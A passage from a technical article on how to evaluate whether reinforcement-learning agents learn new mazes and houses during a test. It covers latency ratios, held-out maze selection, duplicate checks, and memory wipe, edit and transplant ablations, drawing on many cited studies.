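|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% |
| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% |

All of the improvement came between the first and second attempts. After that the paths grew slightly longer again, perhaps because training had never rewarded the agent for remembering anything beyond a second attempt.

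Testing a random agent shows whether a second attempt is easier for reasons unrelated to the agent. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) repeated the experiment in small mazes, where a random agent took 188.6 steps on the first attempt and 187.7 on the second. The paper's own agent, which could look back at its earlier steps directly, went from 50.3 steps to 34.8. The start and goal stayed the same for the two attempts, so an agent could do well by repeating its first path without the detours.

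The experiment therefore shows that information from the agent's first attempt at a new maze helped it finish the second in fewer steps, but not whether the agent had remembered a map or only a route. Duan and colleagues do not report the shortest possible paths, so it is hard to judge how good 39.1 steps is. Their figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly between runs.

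The paper reports that the agent "improved" in 91.7% of the small mazes and 71.4% of the large ones, but these figures include every maze where the second path was no longer than the first. An agent that walked the same fixed route twice would therefore score 100%. Counting only the mazes where the second path was shorter would avoid this.

### Longer curves and reference lines

Two attempts are too few when learning is gradual. In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020) tested agents in neighbourhoods built from street photographs of a city the agents had not seen in training. Each time an agent reached its goal, it got a new start and a new goal in the same neighbourhood. The best agent needed fewer and fewer steps, until it matched the shortest possible path after 10 to 15 goals. A latency ratio would have averaged the inefficient early trips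 with the optimal later ones and understated what the agent eventually learnt.

A flat curve is hard to interpret without a reference line. In a simpler game on a 4 × 4 grid, Ritter and colleagues compared their agents with the shortest path and with an ideal searcher that explores efficiently but forgets everything once it reaches a goal. Older designs matched the forgetful searcher, so they explored well, but their score alone could have been mistaken for learning. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compared its agent with people on 30 held-out tasks. Both scored higher on their last attempt when they had more attempts, so the tasks left something to learn.

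A random policy is a useful reference for low performance. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) found flat curves in a cooking game with unfamiliar partners. The trained agents often did worse than random ones, so perfect play clearly did not explain the flat curves.

A long curve can also show forgetting. Wang and colleagues ran their agents for 4,000 steps, eight times as long as a training episode, and counted successes in each block of 500 steps. Their own design, which has a fixed-size memory, maintained its performance, while designs whose memory grows with every step got worse.

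### How the measures mislead

Both ratios need at least two arrivals, so they exclude episodes with fewer, which are often the ones in which the agent did worst. An average time to the first arrival also leaves out episodes in which the agent never arrived. In Mirowski and colleagues' small changing-goal maze, the recurrent agent in the table reached the goal in all 100 test episodes and took 14.0 seconds on average to find it. A variant with more auxiliary training tasks averaged 11.5 seconds but found the goal in 81 episodes. Counting each of the other 19 as 25 seconds would already raise its average to 14.1. Attempt curves can leave out failures too. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) excludes from its curves every environment in which the agent had never come across a reward.

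The latency ratio also leaves out the last, unfinished attempt. If an agent reaches the goal at steps 300 and 400 and then wanders for the remaining 800 steps, its ratio is 3, the same as the successful learner's. The remedy is to count a failed attempt as taking the full time limit and to report the success rate beside the average. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (2026) counts failed runs this way, but it excludes the first six runs in each maze because they vary so much, and those runs matter most in a test for learning. Counting failures this way changes the averages for Duan and colleagues' small mazes only from 52.4 and 39.1 steps to about 53.8 and 39.9, so failures do not explain their result.

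Restarts can put the agent closer to the goal than its first start did. If the first start is 60 steps away and later ones average 20, an agent that knew every shortest path from the beginning would still get a latency ratio of 3. Random restarts even this out over many episodes, but only if the first start comes from the same distribution as the rest. Dividing the length of every trip, including the first, by the shortest path from its starting point is safer. Using the same start every time also works, but it lets the agent repeat its path.

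Small rewards along the way are another source of error. Mirowski and colleagues scattered fruit in their mazes to encourage exploration. An agent that collects fruit on its first trip and finds none left afterwards will get faster even without remembering the goal. If the fruit comes back, detours to collect it can hide real learning. Some of their agents trained with every reward capped at 1 point, so an apple was worth as much as the goal, which was otherwise worth 10. Such an agent may return to the goal slowly because it is collecting fruit, even if it remembers where the goal is. The simplest remedy is to remove the small rewards for the test. Dhiman and colleagues did this in one comparison and found no significant change in their measures.

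A poor first attempt makes the gain look larger. In the I-shaped maze, a simpler recurrent agent went from 15.3 seconds to 3.2, a ratio of 4.8. The agent in the table was faster both times, but it went from 8.8 seconds to 2.5, a ratio of only 3.5. Some training methods encourage poor first attempts. In the maze experiment of *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), the training objective depends only on the length of the last path in each maze, so the agent is not penalised for a slow first attempt. The tester should report both times along with their ratio, and compare the first time with that of an efficient searcher that has never seen the maze.

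Averaging the ratios from many episodes also adds a bias. Suppose an agent without memory takes either 50 or 150 steps to find the goal, with equal probability each time. The ratio of its first time to its second is 1 in half of the episodes, 3 in a quarter and 1/3 in a quarter, which averages 1.33. The agent seems to improve by a third even though it has learnt nothing. Dividing the average first time by the average second time gives the correct answer of 1.

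If the first attempt is perfect, later ones cannot be better, and the ratio is 1 whether or not the agent can learn. Dhiman and colleagues therefore regard the latency ratio as meaningful only when the agent does not know the goal's position beforehand. Even then, an agent may do all its adapting early in the first attempt. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* describes simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction, identified it within the first few steps, and ran almost perfectly from then on. Plotting performance step by step within the first attempt would show this adaptation, but plotting it by attempt would not. For mazes, the remedy is to choose layouts and goal positions that the agent cannot work out from its first few views and cannot have stored in training.

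## Choosing which mazes to hold out of training

A held-out maze is one the agent never entered during training, but it can still share many features with the training mazes. It may have the same walls as a training maze but a goal in a different room, or it may differ in its walls, colours and even controls. The more information about the maze the agent's weights could already hold, the weaker a good score is as evidence of test-time learning.

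### What to change between training and testing

An evaluator can change the start, the goal, the appearance, the layout or the rules. After each change, some knowledge from training remains useful:

| New in the test | What the weights may still supply |
|---|---|
| Start position | The best move from every position in the maze |
| Goal position | The map, so that the agent only has to find the goal |
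| Wall colours and textures | Complete routes, if the agent ignores decoration |
| Layout | A general search habit |
| Rules, such as which action moves the agent forward | A search habit, and a list of the rules met in training |

Co-players can be new as well, though testing with unfamiliar ones needs a design of its own.

A test that changes only a maze's appearance can be mistaken for a harder one. Dhiman and colleagues describe an earlier study whose unseen maps had new textures but the same walls as the training maps. Success on those maps showed that the agents could ignore textures.

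A task that hides only the target's position may also be too easy. In *Benchmarking General-Purpose In-Context Learning*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that must move towards a hidden target on open ground. An ideal learner would locate the target in at most three steps by comparing the rewards for walking in different directions. They argue that training on such narrow variation encourages agents to identify the task instead of learning it from scratch. Their benchmark, Maze World, randomises the walls, the textures, the positions of several targets and the order in which the agent must visit them.

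The rules of held-out mazes need to be checked for overlap with training, just as the walls do. In the hidden 15 × 15 mazes of Wang, Xue and colleagues, the five actions are shuffled differently from task to task, so the agent must also work out its controls. But five actions can be shuffled in only 120 ways, and training covered at least 16,000 mazes, so the agent had almost certainly met every arrangement. In the test, it therefore only has to recognise which arrangement is in use, even though the walls are new. Setting aside 20 of the 120 arrangements for the test would make the controls new too.

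### How far the test should lie from training

The easiest way to make test mazes is to run the training generator again with new random seeds. Each maze is new, but its size, typical corridor length and number of dead ends match those of the training mazes, so any habit that suits the generator's mazes will still work.

A harder test uses mazes that fall outside the training range on some setting, usually size. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) reports that agents trained on 15 × 15 grids solved more than half of a set of 51 × 51 mazes. The best of them succeeded in 101 × 101 mazes only 8% of the time.

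Larger mazes are harder even for agents trained on mazes of that size, so the effect of size has to be separated from the effect of unfamiliarity. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) compares models trained on different maze sizes, although they learnt from solved examples instead of exploring. Models trained on 5 × 5 mazes gave the correct path in 80.6% of new 5 × 5 mazes and 9.3% of 9 × 9 mazes. Models trained on 9 × 9 mazes gave the correct path in 53.7% of mazes that size. The gap between 53.7% and 9.3% is therefore the fair measure of how much unfamiliarity lowered the first group's score.

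A model that has practised on neither set can sometimes serve as the reference. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) compares robot-control systems on standard tasks and on tasks with unseen or randomised arrangements. Without any preparation for the benchmark, the language model GPT-6 Astra scored 32.67% on the standard tasks and 28.33% on the unseen or randomised ones. If neither set was familiar to it, the second set is somewhat harder, so an agent whose score falls by four points on that set need not have memorised anything.

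The third option is to hold out mazes from a different generator. Generators based on depth-first search normally produce long, winding corridors with exactly one path between any two places, so an agent can reach any goal by following one wall. In a maze with loops, the same agent can circle one block forever and miss a goal elsewhere. Testing on mazes with loops can therefore reveal a reliance on wall-following that new seeds from the original generator would not.

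The more a held-out maze differs from the training mazes, the more strongly success in it suggests test-time learning. But failure also becomes harder to explain, because the agent may be unable to learn or may be unable to interpret what it observes. Testing on mazes with several degrees of difference helps, with results reported separately for each and a sample of training mazes included for comparison.

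### Checking for near-duplicates

Different random seeds can produce the same task. Wang, Xue and colleagues used a dark room with 64 squares, which allows at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of start, key and door positions. They reserved a million seeds for training and 256 others for the final test. They state that no test layout occurs in training, but separate seeds alone could not ensure this. Training covered about 16,000 tasks, so about 6% of randomly drawn test layouts, or 15 out of 256, would match a training layout exactly. About 98% would share their key and door positions with some training layout.

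In that room the overlap does little harm. The key and the door are hidden from the agent, and the room looks the same in every task, so the agent has to search even if the same arrangement appeared in training. Duplicates matter much more when the agent can recognise the maze from its walls.

For grid mazes, the evaluator can compare every test maze with every training maze, wall by wall. A 5 × 5 grid has 40 places where a wall can separate two rooms, and two unrelated mazes differ in a little under half of them. The nearest of 1,000 training mazes will differ from a test maze in far fewer places just by chance. A sensible benchmark for that distance is the distance between each training maze and its nearest neighbour in the training set. If the agent has only a first-person view, the comparison should include rotated copies, because rotating the whole maze with its start and goal changes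 nothing the agent can see.

Counting the walls that differ between two mazes can still mislead, because the mazes may differ only in their dead ends and share a solution, while moving a single wall can force a completely different route. A 5 × 5 grid has hundreds of millions of loop-free layouts but only 8,512 possible routes between opposite corners. If the start and goal are in those corners, a new maze can easily have the same solution as one of 1,000 training mazes. The evaluator should therefore also replay the training routes in the test mazes and count how many reach the goal.

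A simple program can turn this check into a baseline. It stores the shortest route for every training maze, follows the route for the maze that best fits the walls observed so far, and switches to another when a new observation contradicts that match. Its score on the test mazes is roughly what an agent could achieve through task recognition alone, so an agent that scores no higher has not shown that it can do more than recognise training mazes. For realistic buildings, where such comparisons are difficult, it is safest to hold out whole buildings, so that no test scene is a training house with rearranged furniture.

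### From everything fixed to everything random

Dhiman and colleagues tested a simplified version of Mirowski and colleagues' recurrent, depth-predicting agent in stages. They generated 1,100 random 3D mazes by depth-first search and kept 100 of them out of training. The agent received a first-person image, its last action and its last reward. Each episode lasted 1,200 steps, and the agent restarted whenever it reached the goal. The goal was worth 10 points and scattered apples 1 point each, while a small penalty discouraged the agent from moving along the walls. Wall textures varied at random.

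In the first four stages, each agent trained and was tested in a single maze, and the researchers repeated this for ten mazes. In the fifth, an agent trained on all 1,000 training mazes and then faced the same ten, which were among them. The table gives the two measures from the previous section, the latency ratio (first search time over later return time) and distance inefficiency (later path length over the shortest possible):

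| Stage | Goal | Start | Maze | Latency ratio | Distance inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Near 1 expected | Near 1 |
| 2 | Fixed | Random | Fixed | Near 1 expected | Near 1 |
| 3 | New each episode | Fixed | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 4 | New each episode | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 5 | New each episode | Random | Drawn from 1,000 | Near 1 | Large |

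When the goal was fixed, the agents took nearly the shortest path to it, as they would if they had memorised the route in training. When the goal moved between episodes, they returned to it faster than they had first found it, although not by the shortest path. They had therefore learnt something about the goal's position during the episode, in a maze whose walls they already knew. In the fifth stage they lost this ability and took about as long to return to the goal as to find it the first time.

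The results were no better in the 100 unseen mazes, where neither measure showed any use of the map. The average reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then stayed level at 500 and 1,000. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agent had learnt an average exploration strategy, and that 100 mazes were varied enough to teach it.

The researchers also tested the agent trained on 1,000 mazes on two simple maps, each with only two paths to the goal. In a square loop, it took the shorter path 50.4% of the time (±12.8 points), no better than chance, because it set off in whatever direction it was facing. The second map had a junction where the choice did not depend on the initial heading, and there the agent took the shorter path 42.6% of the time (±35.1 points). An agent that guessed on the first of six attempts and chose correctly on the rest would average about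 92%.

Results on the second map vary so widely that the average doesn't show whether the agent chose at random or preferred one side. The maps also differed from the training mazes, which were generated by depth-first search and so normally had only one path to the goal. Training had therefore probably never rewarded the agent for choosing the shorter of two paths. The results on the two-path maps are good evidence that the agent did not plan shortest paths, but weaker evidence about whether it remembered the goal.

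The agent failed to use the map in unseen mazes and, in the fifth stage, also in mazes from its training set. If it had memorised the training mazes, it should have done about as well in them as the single-maze agents in stage 4. It had apparently neither memorised the 1,000 mazes nor acquired a way of learning them. An evaluator who tested only unseen mazes could not have known this, and might naturally have concluded that the agent had memorised its training mazes and that its stored routes failed elsewhere.

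These results come from one 2018 algorithm and do not set a limit for reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues' agent had already improved on its second attempt in new mazes.

### Why success in a new maze is not enough

A search habit transfers to new mazes just as a learning ability does. The agents that went from 15 × 15 grids to 51 × 51 mazes succeeded more than half the time, though they had no earlier attempt to learn from. *From Memories to Maps* suggests that a habit may also explain why learning was more stable in tree-shaped mazes than in open grids. An agent in an unfamiliar part of the tree can move back towards the root until it reaches a place it knows.

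Removing an agent's long-term memory shows how much it can achieve with habits learned in training. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained a version of their agent that could use only the most recent steps, up to 32. In held-out 15 × 15 mazes it reached 73.8% of the goals, compared with 80.4% for the full agent. On its own, the 73.8% could be mistaken for evidence that the agent was learning the mazes. In the dark room, the same restriction cut the number of doors opened in 500 steps from 29.1 to 2.0. Both tests used held-out tasks, but long-term memory was nearly indispensable only in the dark room.

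Stored advice can also transfer to new layouts. The robot system in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* keeps a written memory of lessons from earlier practice. With that memory fixed during the test, it succeeded in 83.1% of runs in familiar layouts and 87.5% in unfamiliar ones. It could not use what it found in one test run to help it in the next, so its success in new layouts came from general lessons and what it observed during each run.

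The remedy is to choose tasks that an agent cannot reliably solve on its first attempt, and then require it to improve over later attempts. Wang, Lin and colleagues make this part of their definition of general-purpose in-context learning, which requires an agent to start a new task with low ability, improve greatly from experience within it, and keep improving over a long period. They recommend plotting performance at each point in the episode.

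A time limit can make the first attempt hard. Suppose the shortest path takes 12 steps and an efficient searcher needs between 12 and 72, with every length equally likely. With a limit of 24 steps, the searcher succeeds on only 20% of first attempts, but an agent that has found the goal and remembers the way has twice the steps it needs. Failed attempts still help a learner, because it can rule out the corridors it has searched.

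Wang, Lin and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant while drawing it from 1, 10, 100 or 10,000 mazes. In unseen mazes, agents trained on more mazes did worse at the start of an episode but better towards the end. In training mazes, performance mostly declined as the number of mazes grew. The researchers suspect that adding mazes shifted the agents from identifying mazes to learning them. An evaluator who looked only at the start of episodes, or only at training mazes, would have ranked the agents in nearly the opposite order to one who looked at the end of episodes in unseen mazes.

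A low starting score may only mean that the agent is incompetent, so the gain must also be large. The benchmark's own navigation agent did not clearly meet this requirement. It learnt by imitating a hand-written navigator, and in live tests it was not obviously better than a version that could use only about nine steps of history. Its predictions of what it would see next did improve with experience, so its memory was useful for something other than choosing actions.

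### Agents in unfamiliar houses

Later agents have improved from one attempt to the next in buildings they had not trained in. In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to find small objects, such as a banana or a box of crackers, in virtual houses. It worked from camera images and its own movements. On each attempt it started at a random position, received the name of an object and had 500 steps to find it. The walls, furniture and objects stayed in place between attempts, so what the robot saw on one search could help with the next.

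In unseen houses, the success rate rose from 23% on the first attempt to 43% after 15 attempts. Path efficiency, which counts failures as zero, rose from 0.07 to 0.188, partly because the robot failed less often. Dividing by the success rate gives the average efficiency of successful attempts, which rose from about 0.30 to 0.44, so the robot also took more direct paths.

Two controls support the view that the agent was learning. Elawady and colleagues tested versions that could not use earlier attempts, and their success rate stayed at around 20%. This is roughly the rate expected from a general ability to search houses, and it is close to the full agent's score on its first attempt. The researchers also placed the objects at random, so the agent could not rely on knowing where people usually keep things.

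Success improved from attempt to attempt only after long training. Versions trained for up to 157 million steps had flat attempt curves. Between 262 million and 367 million steps, success on the first attempt rose by 2 points, while success after 15 attempts rose by 10. An evaluation with only one attempt per house would have missed most of that progress. A flat curve like the one Dhiman and colleagues found may therefore reflect too little training as well as an unsuitable design.

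Elawady and colleagues warn that an agent has no incentive to use its memory if it can fit the training set without it. Their training set contained 333 object arrangements in 37 houses. In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that periodically compresses its experience into a short summary, which it keeps as memory. They used the same houses but 11,100 arrangements. They also placed fewer objects, because an agent can do well in a cluttered house by heading for the fullest rooms and guessing.

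In 12 unseen houses with 108 object arrangements, the agent continued to improve for about 10,000 steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 4,096. Its success rate levelled off at about 60%. A version that could not use earlier attempts did much worse. The agent adapted to new houses and arrangements, but the 20 types of object were the same as in training. Gupta and colleagues left out new types because failure to recognise an object would be hard to separate from failure to remember where it was. Twelve houses are also a small sample, however many arrangements each contains.

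*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) trained several designs on recordings from 100 mazes, then gave each design 30 attempts in 20 unseen mazes. Only the paper's own design, which retrieves relevant past experience from an external memory, improved. It earned an average reward of 0.65 in the training mazes but 0.4 in the new ones, so it probably relied partly on what it had stored about the training mazes.

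The training procedure also matters. In *StateLinFormer* (2026), an agent whose memory persisted throughout training succeeded on 77% of tasks in unseen mazes, compared with 64% for the same design trained without persistent memory. The average number of steps fell from 249 to 189, with each failure counted as 500 steps. Among successful tasks alone, it fell only from about 108 to 96, so most of the difference came from reaching the goal more often. These figures combine many tasks in each maze, so they do not show whether later searches were faster than earlier ones. The dark-room agents of Wang, Xue and colleagues, which rarely succeeded on the first attempt but usually did by the ninth, satisfy both parts of the criterion.

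### Fixing the test set in advance

Held-out mazes lose their value if developers use them to make decisions. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 50%, and each tries the same 100 mazes. By luck alone, the best will score about 59%. If the developers publish that version with that score, they have used the mazes to select it, even though no version trained on them. On new mazes, it would probably score about 50%. Developers can inflate the score in a similar way if they look at the results and then discard mazes that seem unfair.

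Wang, Xue and colleagues guarded against this by dividing their tasks into three groups, for training, development and final confirmation. They used the last version of each agent, whatever its score, and changed nothing for the longer tests. For each benchmark, they also set a minimum difference that would count, such as one extra door per 500 steps. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues chose the memory limit for one of their experiments from curves they had already measured in the unseen houses. The experiment still shows that a limited memory can work well in those houses, but it is a weaker test of how the same limit would perform in others.

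Before the first test run, an evaluator should write down the generator and its settings, the seeds, the number of attempts, the time limit, the measures and the rule for removing duplicates. If a bug makes some mazes impossible to solve, the evaluator should apply the fix to every agent and report the scores from before and after it.

Keeping the test environments from developers offers further protection. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses a semi-private set for its verified scores. These scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its context, because context management can change what the model retains from earlier in the episode. A ranking of models should therefore use a single harness, so that differences in context management don't affect it.

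## Erasing and reading the agent's memory

Testing an agent in a held-out maze limits how much it can rely on its weights, but success there does not show that it used anything it found during the episode. The agent may get faster because later starts happen to be nearer the goal, or because it has already collected the fruit that delayed it earlier. A tester can check whether the agent is using what it found by erasing its memory and seeing whether the improvement disappears.

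### Wiping the memory between attempts

The tester runs the same agent in the same maze twice, with the same start positions and the same random events. In one run the memory state carries over between attempts as usual. In the other, the tester resets it to its starting value before each attempt. The contribution of memory to attempt $k$ is then

$$M_k = L_k^{\text{wiped}} - L_k^{\text{kept}},$$

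where $L_k$ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal. Suppose an agent needs 300 steps on its first attempt and 100 on its fifth. If the fifth takes 300 steps after a wipe, memory accounts for the whole gain. If it takes 180, memory accounts for only 80 of the 200 steps saved, and the other 120 have some other cause, such as easier starts.

Wiping the agent's memory between attempts does not change the performance of an agent that follows a fixed route. A learner has to search again on every attempt, and an agent that relies on task recognition has to look around again to identify the maze. The wipe can therefore identify fixed-route agents, but distinguishing recognition from learning still requires held-out mazes.

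The wipe has to cover everything that the agent carries between attempts, which may include more than activations or a list of past steps. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, describe an agent whose memory within an attempt consists of the weights of a small inner network. The agent adjusts these weights at every step, even during the test:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; k_t, v_t).$$

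Here $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the inner weights and $\eta_t$ is the size of the adjustment. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the inner network predicts one transformed version of the latest input, $v_t$, from another, $k_t$. The rest of the network stays frozen, so the inner weights belong to the memory state. The inner weights start afresh on each attempt, and only a short summary of each finished attempt carries over to the next. A tester who reset the inner weights between attempts but kept the summaries would therefore erase nothing that the agent would otherwise have kept.

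Wang and colleagues carried out the kept-or-wiped comparison in MazeRunner, an existing benchmark of hidden 15 × 15 mazes. An attempt ends once the agent has reached three goals in order, or after 500 steps. The agent observes its own position, its distance from the nearest walls and the coordinates of the goals, but it has to discover the rest of the layout and what each action does. Each agent stayed in one maze for 4,000 steps. The table gives the average number of goals it reached:

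| Design | First 500 steps: kept | First 500: wiped | Last 500: kept | Last 500: wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size summary | 25.0 | 21.4 | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| Trained without long-term memory | 18.4 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Recurrent network | 17.6 | 14.9 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| *Memo* | 19.5 | 21.1 | 1.8 | 22.2 |
| Full history | 8.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Wang and colleagues designed the fixed-size summary themselves. By the end, the agent using it reached 20% more goals with its memory kept than with it wiped, so experience from earlier attempts helped, although most of the agent's performance did not depend on that experience. The advantage was already 3.6 goals in the first 500 steps, which is time for about eight attempts, so the agent probably learnt most of what it could use within the first few.

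With its memory kept, this agent reached 1.6 more goals in the last 500 steps than in the first 500. With its memory wiped, it still reached 0.8 more, so about half of the increase did not depend on remembering earlier attempts. Without the wiped-memory results, the whole increase would have looked like learning. The increase with memory wiped may come from how goals are counted, because the first 500 steps begin at the start of an attempt, whereas the last 500 can begin when the agent is almost at a goal.

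The version trained without long-term memory still remembers up to 32 recent steps, and the wipe lowered its score by about one goal. This indicates roughly how much of the drop in other designs comes from forgetting the last few steps.

A memory kept from an earlier attempt includes what the agent found out about its controls, which a wiped agent has to work out again, so the comparison does not show that the agents learnt the walls. Replacing the memory with one from a different maze with the same controls could separate knowledge of the controls from knowledge of the layout. Any remaining drop in performance would then come from not knowing the layout, or from being misled by the wrong one.

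By the last 500 steps, wiping the memory greatly improved the performance of *Memo*, Gupta and colleagues' design, which keeps every summary it makes. MazeRunner training tasks contained only one attempt, so no design had been trained with a memory full of earlier attempts. If an agent does better after a wipe, its memory may have held useful facts about the maze that it could no longer use.

The full-history transformer got worse even when its memory was wiped. It reached 0.7 goals in the last 500 steps, compared with about 2.2 in a standard single attempt with the same time limit. Wiping the memory evidently did not restore the conditions of a first attempt, and Wang and colleagues conclude that accumulated history alone cannot explain the decline. They report these results without margins of error and treat them as descriptive.

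### Wiping a trained agent and training one without memory

Wiping an agent's memory shows how much that agent relies on it, while training another agent without memory shows how well an agent can do the task without it. The two results can differ widely, because an agent that has always had a memory was never required to manage without one during training.

In the dark room with the hidden key and door, only the version trained with its long-term memory reset every 32 steps had a success rate that stayed near its first-attempt level. An attempt there can last 50 actions, so this version could forget the start of an attempt before finishing it. Its flat curve shows that the task requires memory of more than 32 steps. Wiping memory between attempts would show how much the other agents gained from earlier attempts.

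In a simpler example, a cue at the first step of a T-shaped maze shows whether the reward is to the left or the right, and the agent then walks down a corridor of 128 cells to a junction that looks the same in every task. Every design with long-term memory succeeded in all the test tasks. The version without it always turned the same way and succeeded in 51.4%. Random guessing could also give a success rate near 50%, so it helps to report the results for each cue separately. An agent that always turns left scores 100% when the cue points left and 0% when it points right, while one that guesses scores about 50% on both.

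The other agents' perfect scores show that they remembered the cue, but not that they could learn a new maze. Both versions of the task occurred in training, so the weights can hold the correct response to each cue.

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained agent while resetting its fixed-size summary every 32 steps. In the T-maze, its performance fell to the level of an agent that always turns the same way. In a card-counting task and in long runs of MazeRunner, it did clearly worse than the version trained without long-term memory. The card task requires keeping count of the cards dealt from each of four categories, and the version trained without long-term memory still answered 68% of questions correctly. That version had learnt to make good use of recent cards. The agent with the summary had learnt to rely on it and did not switch to using recent cards when the summary was reset.

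A large drop after a wipe can therefore exaggerate how much the task requires memory. It can also come from damage unrelated to knowledge of the maze. An agent wiped halfway down a corridor may lose track of which way it was facing or what its last action did. If the tester sets the memory to zeros but training always began from some other value, the network has to act from a state it has never been in. Wang and colleagues' summary has a learnt starting value, so a proper wipe must restore that value.

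The safest approach is to wipe the agent's memory only when it returns to the start, then compare its next attempt with a true first attempt in similar conditions. If the two differ, the wipe has either left some of the memory intact or disrupted the agent in some other way. Wiping the memory at several points in the same maze also helps, because an agent that has only lost track of its position should recover within a few steps, while one that has forgotten where the goal is has to search for it.

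### Editing part of the experience

A complete wipe cannot show which part of the agent's experience it was using. For this, Run and Ding propose finer edits, which are easiest to make when the memory is a written record of past steps, as in a transformer. The weights and the current situation stay the same, and only the record changes. Applied to a maze, the main edits are:

| Edit to the record | Shortcut it can expose |
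|---|---|
| Delete all of it | Succeeding through a fixed route or search habit, with no need of experience |
| Keep only the latest part | Reacting to the last few rewards or moves |
| Change the order of earlier attempts | Copying whichever path came last |
| Delete the rewards but keep the paths | Imitating past behaviour whether or not it worked |
| Replace it with experience from another maze | Following any successful-looking path |

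The effect of shuffling the agent's memory depends on what is shuffled. If the maze stays the same, what the agent saw on earlier attempts remains true in any order, so an agent that has learnt the maze should lose little when whole attempts are reordered. Shuffling individual steps is more drastic, but the entries still make up a complete map if each one records the position before a move, the move and the position after it. If each entry holds only a view and an action, the order is part of the evidence, and any agent that learns the maze from these entries will do worse without it. When even that shuffle makes no difference, the agent may be using the views only to identify which training maze it is in.

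An agent limited to its most recent steps may do worse for reasons other than the missing experience. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer that could attend only to the last 40 steps. In ordinary MazeRunner attempts, it reached 75.0% of the goals, against 80.4% for the fixed-size summary, a difference that did not meet their standard for consistency. In the dark room it opened 24.1 doors, against 29.1, so older experience mattered more there. In runs of 4,000 steps, it opened only a few doors or reached only a few goals in the last 500. But its steps were numbered from the start of the task, and training never went beyond step 500, so unfamiliar step numbers may have caused the drop instead of missing experience.

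Edited records therefore need matched controls. Run and Ding recommend that the original and edited versions be identical except for the change under test, with the same length, format and amount of useful evidence. They measure the harm from misleading experience as

$$S_{\text{stale}} = J(\text{valid}) - J(\text{valid} + \text{stale}),$$

where $J$ is the agent's average reward, "valid" is experience that is true of the current maze, and "stale" is experience that is not. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of mazes with valid experience alone and in 50% once the tester adds ten runs from another maze. The sensitivity is 30 points. If ten runs' worth of blank entries would have reduced success to 55%, however, most of the drop came from the longer record, and only five points came from false information.

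Run and Ding also advise using misleading experience that looks convincing, such as a run that was highly successful in the maze it came from. An agent can easily ignore a run of aimless wandering, so ignoring one proves little.

Agents that look up past experience in an external store need another check, because the store may contain a near-copy of the test maze. The agent can then retrieve a ready-made route even if its weights have memorised nothing. A tester can compare normal retrieval with random retrieval of the same number of entries, and can rerun the test after removing all entries from training, so that the store holds only the agent's experience from the current episode.

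### Transplanting a memory

Wiping or deleting memory usually makes an agent perform worse, but poor performance can have many causes. Giving the agent a memory from another task tests a more specific prediction, that it will behave as though it were in that task.

Wang and colleagues' transplant in the dark room sent the agent towards the other task's key. As a second control, besides the agent's own memory, they reset the summary to its starting value at the same moment in some runs. The agent with the transplanted summary visited the wrong key position far more often than the agent with the reset summary, and it opened fewer doors for the rest of the task. Mere disruption of the network would not easily explain why false information hurt performance more than no information. In the card task, the agent gave the other task's counts until it next rewrote its summary, then moved partly back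 towards the correct ones.

In an older experiment, Wijmans and colleagues tested how much an agent's memory contained by passing it to a second agent. One of their blind agents travelled between two points in a house, and the second agent then used its final memory to make the same trip. The second agent found shorter paths, including shortcuts through places where the first had never been. The memory must therefore have held more than a list of the first agent's moves. But the second agent had been trained to use such memories, so its success does not prove that the first agent could have taken the same shortcuts.

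*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* reports transplanting an agent's memory state within a single maze. The agents sensed only the 3 × 3 cells around them, in 10 × 10 grids where each cell had a 30% chance of being an obstacle. They reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 unseen layouts. An agent normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good path. When the researchers gave it the memory state from the best path through the same maze, it took about 50 steps.

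The researchers then looked for the parts of the memory that best matched the shape of the agent's path. When they kept those parts and randomised the rest, the agent still took about 50 steps, but when they randomised only the matching parts, it took about 250 again. This is good evidence that the matching parts help the agent find its way quickly. In the paper's introduction, the researchers make the stronger claim that disturbing these parts doubled path length and halved success, but their histograms of settling times show only that the benefit of the transplant disappeared.

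If the agent takes a shorter path after a transplant, the new state might contain a map, the best route, or, in a maze from training, a label that retrieves a route stored in the weights. The tester could distinguish a map from a route by moving the agent to a part of the maze off the best route. To rule out a label, the tester must use a maze the agent never trained in.

### Reading the goal's position from memory

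Researchers can also read the memory without changing it. They record the memory state in many tasks, along with a fact about each task, such as the position of the goal. They then fit a decoder to predict that fact from the memory state. They must test the decoder on other tasks, because it may have memorised which memory state belongs to which task.

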